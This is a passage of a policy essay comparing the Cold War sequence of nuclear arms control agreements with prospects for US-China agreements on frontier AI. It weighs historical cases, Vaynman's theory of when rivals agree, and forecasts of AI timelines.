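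However, a full ban was not achievable in 1963, because the two sides were still arguing about inspections and Kennedy would have struggled to get two-thirds of the Senate to approve one. Without the partial ban, the two sides would probably have done more testing in the air.

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how much of the danger the partial measure removes. Suppose ending all tests would be worth 10 to the public, in arbitrary units, and 7 of the 10 comes from ending fallout, which a partial ban would achieve. Even if the partial ban destroyed any chance of a full ban, the public should accept it unless a full ban would otherwise have a better than 70 percent chance. If the partial ban secured only 1 of the 10, accepting it on the same terms would be a mistake whenever a full ban had more than a 10 percent chance.

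AI could resemble the second case. A rule that covered only publicly released models would address harms that people can see, while companies kept training and using dangerous models in private. If the greatest danger came from the private models, the rule would calm the public without removing much of the risk.

### How one agreement could prepare the next

Supporters of a step-by-step approach argue that an early agreement might create trust, a community of experts, working institutions, better monitoring and political support at home. The series of nuclear agreements includes an example and a counterexample for each.

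A government may be more willing to make an ambitious agreement with a rival that has kept a modest one. In September 1991, two months after signing START I, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and neither man asked for inspections. Trust was not the only motive, since a failed coup in Moscow that August had made the Americans worry about the safety of Soviet warheads. The two sides had little trust in each other when they negotiated the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the two countries concluded it while the Soviet Union was still violating the ABM Treaty. They argue that a government needs to believe that its rival sees a benefit in the deal, but not necessarily that the rival will comply.

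Experts seem to have mattered most for the ABM Treaty. American scientists had argued through the 1960s, often at unofficial meetings with Soviet colleagues, that missile defenses would only provoke each side into building more missiles. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Johnson put the argument to Soviet Premier Kosygin, warning of "colossal costs" without much gain in security. Kosygin rejected the argument when he met Johnson that June, but his government signed the treaty five years later. (It may also have wanted to stop an American system that was better than its own.)

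The INF Treaty had a different origin. In 1981, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle persuaded President Reagan to propose a limit of zero, and six years later Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted. Perkovich cites the proposal as an example of how hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons.

Institutions passed on practical skills from one treaty to the next. The agency that the United States created in 1988 to carry out the INF inspections later carried out those under START I, so American inspectors already had experience. But New START, the 2010 treaty that eventually replaced START I, expired without a successor despite having a joint commission for settling disputes and more than 300 completed inspections.

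Satellites that could count missile silos helped make SALT I possible, and seismologists' joint work gave the comprehensive test ban its monitoring system. In the 1974 treaty, however, the two governments chose a limit that let them continue most of the tests they wanted. The limit was 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and it had little to do with detection, since seismologists could by then pick up far smaller explosions.

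Political support at home is the most doubtful of the five. Campaigners and lawmakers who wanted to end all testing eventually got Congress to halt American tests in 1992, which helped clear the way for the comprehensive ban. But earlier agreements often strengthened their opponents. Perkovich writes that American military leaders usually have to endorse an agreement before politicians will support it, and that they receive money for other weapons in return. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using the SALT talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". After the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made his support conditional on funding for a new submarine and a new bomber.

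An American president who wanted a limit on AI training might have to make a similar concession, such as more funding for military AI that the limit did not cover.

### Politics as the cause of both

A simpler explanation for the sequence is that good political relations produced both the small agreements and the large ones. The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty there the next day. The naval agreement is unlikely to have led to the other two, since they were signed only a day later. All three came out of détente, the period when the superpowers were trying to improve relations.

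The timing of the other agreements fits this explanation too. Progress stopped when relations worsened, whereas it should have been fairly steady if each agreement made the next one easier. The Senate never ratified SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in 1983. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the two deepest treaties followed within about six years.

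*Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, finds that agreements became relatively easy once the Soviet collapse had removed the ideological hostility. In Cameron's account, the treaties were also a product of larger political aims, because the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance. Perkovich repeats a joke by Cold War critics that arms control is possible only when relations are so good that nobody needs it, but he thinks arms control and political relations improve each other.

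A comparison from 1991 suggests that earlier agreements did matter. Relations between Washington and Moscow were equally good whichever nuclear weapons they were discussing. They signed a treaty with a dozen kinds of inspection for long-range weapons, which they had been negotiating over since 1969. They had no earlier treaty on short-range weapons to build on and made only the parallel pledges, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to fulfill its own. The earlier work didn't create the political opening, but it may have determined what the governments could do with it. However, short-range weapons are also harder to check. Perkovich notes that attempts to limit them failed partly because nobody could verify whether an aircraft was carrying nuclear or conventional bombs.

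Political disputes may now disrupt arms control even more than they used to. During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other quarrels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia now refuses to keep them separate, and China suspended talks on nuclear stability in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Similar disputes could disrupt an AI incident channel and anything that grew out of it.

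### How the nuclear limits came apart

Agreements can build on each other, but the loss of one can also lead to the loss of another. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defenses against countries such as Iran and North Korea. The next day Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023.

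New START was the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and took effect in February 2011 for ten years. Two weeks after Biden took office, he and Putin extended it for another five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep observing the limits for a year after the treaty expired, though without verification. Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the Kremlin, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The UN has warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*).

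The Federation of American Scientists says that no treaty caps long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. But there was also a gap after SALT I expired in 1977, because SALT II never took effect. For years, the United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly to the limits voluntarily. The Federation estimates that the U.S. and Russian arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers fully, which it considers highly unlikely.

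The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* blamed the American search for an improved agreement that included China. By its account, Moscow had proposed keeping the main limits for the time being. Six months after the expiry, the newspaper's source said that no dialogue was taking place. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time. In this case, holding out for an ambitious agreement left both countries without a modest one. China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on cutting arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller.

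In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a nuclear dialogue but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, the Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," Trump said of nuclear weapons.

The modest agreements between the United States and Russia have lasted longer than the ambitious ones. The two countries still have the hotline, set up 63 years ago, as well as the partial test ban, the launch notifications and the agreement on incidents at sea, but they have no cap on warheads. The ambitious agreements still had a lasting effect, since the US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000, and each is now around 4,000.

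### When rivals agree, according to Vaynman

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals often reach agreements when they become less sure of each other, and that a common cause of this uncertainty is domestic political change, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests.

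Doubt about how other governments will act can lead to an agreement in two ways. Governments that expected each other to cooperate may have relied on an informal understanding. When they become less confident, they write it down and add light reporting, which Vaynman calls hedging. Governments that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. When they become less certain of that, a deal may be worth the risk if it comes with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this risking.

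Some invented numbers show how the second path works. Suppose an inspected agreement is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies and costs it 6 if the rival cheats. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 90 percent expects

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4

and stays out. If a change of leadership in the rival country lowers that chance to 50 percent, it expects

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

and signs, although it still thinks cheating as likely as not. Without inspections, cheating might cost it 12 instead of 6, and it would stay out even then.

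The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example. At a September 1987 meeting with Reagan, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts too. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's falling popularity, the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and the Republican defeat in that year's midterm elections. Vaynman's earlier dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, provides statistical support. It used agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and popular unrest each made an agreement more likely.

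This explanation is hard to separate from the simpler one that Gorbachev wanted deep cuts. American officials were unsure about him, but he also made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. New leaders can also end agreements, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty and Trump with the Iran deal. Vaynman claims only that political change makes new agreements more likely on average.

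If Vaynman is right, rivals do not need to start with small agreements to reach ambitious ones. The United States and China expect the worst of each other, so a limit on frontier AI would probably include strict inspections from the start, rather than begin with light monitoring and grow stricter over the years. The opportunity for an agreement might also come when prospects look poor. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, as Reagan's lost the Senate in 1986, though a midterm defeat is weaker evidence that foreign policy will change than the arrival of a new president.

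### Twenty-four years compared with forecasts for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to get from the hotline to their first treaty eliminating a class of missiles, and their combined nuclear stockpile roughly doubled in that time. In hindsight, the delay was tolerable because neither side used the weapons.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have likened the new AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". If AI agreements followed the new channel as quickly as nuclear agreements followed the red telephone, they would arrive as follows.

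| Nuclear step | Time after the hotline | Same interval after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First limits on long-range missiles, 1972 | 9 years | 2035 |
| Elimination of a class of missiles, 1987 | 24 years | 2051 |
| Large cuts in long-range weapons, 1991 | 28 years | 2054 |

Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", a basic form of AI with general human abilities, would arrive before 2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform strong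 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047.

These forecasts concern different milestones, and none gives a date for AI becoming uncontrollable. But if AI agreements came at the pace of nuclear ones, the equivalent of the INF Treaty would come after all the forecast dates. The equivalent of SALT I would come in time if Erdil or the institute's panels are right, but much too late if Legg is. SALT I is also a low standard, because it did not count warheads.

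The comparison counts from September 2026, although American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in 2024. Counting from two years earlier would not change the conclusion much. A larger uncertainty is whether AI diplomacy would follow the nuclear pace, because the superpowers went through the sequence only once.

### What a faster sequence would need

Negotiation took up only part of the 24 years. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from the dispute over American missile defenses, and he signed the treaty that December. Negotiators finished the text of the partial test ban in ten days. Both treaties drew on years of earlier proposals, but most of the delay came from waiting until both governments wanted the same thing.

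The United States and China could save time by having engineers test ways of measuring computing power while diplomats are still deciding which incidents to report. The superpowers took such steps one after another, and did not jointly measure each other's nuclear tests until 1988, 14 years after signing the treaty that needed the measurements.

An agreement could also contain its own next steps, as the Montreal Protocol did with its timetable and its procedure for tightening limits. The two governments might promise to review the channel every six months and to open talks on a training limit if tests showed that a model had a particular dangerous ability. Such a promise would make inaction more embarrassing, though it would not force either government to accept a limit.

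Leaders can act even faster without a treaty, as Bush and Gorbachev did with short-range nuclear weapons, but then neither country can check what the other has done. A country could gain a lot by cheating on a limit on AI training, so unverified pledges would probably work only as a stopgap while inspectors prepared.

None of this would create a political opening. If Vaynman is right about what creates openings, governments can at least prepare for the dates when one is more likely. The Chinese Communist Party's next congress, which chooses its leadership, is due in 2027. The United States will have a new president in January 2029. By then, on Legg's forecast, Minimal AGI would probably have arrived.
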